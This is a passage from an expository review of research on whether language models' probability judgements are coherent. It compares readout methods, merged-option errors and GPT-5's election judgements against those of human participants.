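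They measured incoherence as the profit a bookmaker could guarantee per dollar staked. It ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent of 15 models. This measure does not show the direction of the error. In one of their examples, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38 but gave their disjunction 0.82, which is superadditive.

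Asking about all 14 events in one request removed nearly all the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B's answers. A language model writes its answers one after another, so it can make later figures agree with earlier ones, as people can when they see the whole list. Putting all ten questions about an item in one request did not help Jev, whose average departure from complementarity stayed at 0.064. Jev's internal design is not public, so it is unclear whether one of its answers can affect another.

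### What depends on the readout

Li and colleagues calculated Qwen's figures in the table from the probabilities the model assigned to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its answer. They divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They also asked the model to write down probabilities for the two answers.

The average sum for a label and its negation rose from 0.74 with the first-token probabilities to 1.05 with the written ones. The first-token probabilities of a statement and its negation were both below 50% in 196 of 480 pairs. The written probabilities were both below 50% in only 10 pairs, but both above 50% in 47.

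The readout also affected the total for the three labels. Based on Li and colleagues' averages for single labels, the written probabilities totalled about 1.03 and the first-token probabilities about 0.71. The 1.03 combines a total of about 0.91 for the pairs of sentences with one of about 1.22 for the medical questions. The same model can therefore look superadditive or subadditive, depending on the readout and the material.

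Neither readout is obviously the model's real estimate. The chance that an answer starts with "yes" may differ from the probability that the model would write. The 960 written answers were very coarse, with only eight different values, and 70% of them were either 0.05 or 0.95. The Oslo experiment with printed scales showed that people's totals also depend on the response format, but a first-token probability has no close human counterpart.

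### Merging the options

Regrouping options can change their probabilities even when these must total 100%, as with the mechanics' fault trees. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) tested this in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* with decision models that answer questions about images. They merged some options into one and compared the merged option's probability with the sum of its members' probabilities in the original question.

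The smallest of five models gave merged options an average of 11.5 percentage points less than the sum of the probabilities it gave their parts, and the largest gave them 5.4 points less. For one picture, the smallest model gave a 98% probability that a guitar was to the upper left of a dog. When the options were "upper left or bottom right" and "center", it gave the merged option 31%. A bias towards equal shares could not produce this answer, because an equal split between two options is 50%.

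The average of the members' probabilities predicted the merged option's share better than their sum did. This resembles the averaging rule for people, but the model may instead have matched the whole phrase to the picture and given it a lower probability because half of it did not fit. Noh and colleagues did not test that possibility, but they found that more knowledge was not enough to remove the error. Training the smallest model on correct answers raised its accuracy from 61% to 67%, yet merged options still fell 12.3 points short. Training it on regrouped versions of the questions reduced the average mismatch between the original and regrouped answers from 14.8 points to 5.8.

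Noh and colleagues always listed the members of their merged options. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) used packed categories, which don't list their members, and compared the probability of each broad category with the summed probabilities of the narrow labels inside it. For requests to a digital assistant, Jev's two sets of answers placed an average of 35 percentage points of probability in different categories.

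Some of this disagreement came from the category names. When a request asked for help with an electricity bill, Jev assigned 100% to the narrow label "pay bill" but 0% to "banking", the category that contained it. It favoured "utility", a sensible category for an electricity bill, but the dataset used that name for something else. People can misread a category in the same way, as with "some other European city".

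### People and GPT-5 on the same questions

In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) compared GPT-5's judgements with those of 553 Americans in Huang and colleagues' study of the 2020 presidential election. Each participant had made 78 judgements about whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states or combinations of states. For every participant, the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as a person of the same age, gender, education and home state, and as if the result were still unknown.

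| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 1, both candidates in one state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average distance from 1, all four results in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| "A and B" judged more likely than A or B alone | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A or B" judged less likely than A or B alone | 57.5% | 18.7% |

The distances don't show whether a total was above or below 1, but no total can be more than 1 below it. An average distance of 1.25 therefore means that many people's totals for the four results were above 2.

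GPT-5's near-perfect complementarity may be partly due to the procedure. The model had access to its seven most recent questions and answers, and the six questions about single states came first. It could therefore get its figure for Trump in Ohio by subtracting its figure for Biden in Ohio from 100. The people also judged these six events together, yet their answers violated complementarity. Imannezhad and colleagues did not test other memory lengths, so the results do not show how coherent GPT-5 would be if it answered each question separately.

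Knowledge of the 2020 result does not explain the low error rates. In a control with 100 of the same personas and unnamed candidates in the 2028 election, the rates were even lower, at 12.9% for "and" and 14.7% for "or".

The totals also hide a remaining inconsistency. Suppose a model gives Biden a 40% chance of winning Ohio but a 42% chance of winning both Ohio and Michigan, with 5%, 20% and 33% for the other three combinations. The four combinations total 100%, but the model rates winning both states as more likely than winning Ohio. Random misreading would not explain such errors in GPT-5, because in the noise model it would also push the four-way total above 100%.

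The sizes of GPT-5's "and" and "or" errors were almost perfectly correlated across the personas (0.97), while people's were unrelated (0.03). Imannezhad and colleagues say that the correlation fits the quantum model of 2011, though they caution that it could result from the low error rates. The addition rule offers a simpler explanation. If X is zero, then

P(A and B) − P(B) = P(A) − P(A or B).

A positive left side means an "and" error, and a positive right side means an "or" error of the same size. A system that calculated "A or B" from its other three answers would therefore show a perfect correlation between the two errors, regardless of why its answer for "A and B" was too high. GPT-5's values of X would help test this explanation.

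Potash (2026) found in *Latent Coherence* that seven newer models also passed almost all checks of simple totals. A harder test compared a model's direct probability for an event with the sum, over the possible hidden causes, of each cause's probability times the event's probability given that cause. The two figures differed by an average of 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, the two most coherent models. Those gaps are about 2 and 3 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Longer reasoning did not make the answers more coherent. The most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.
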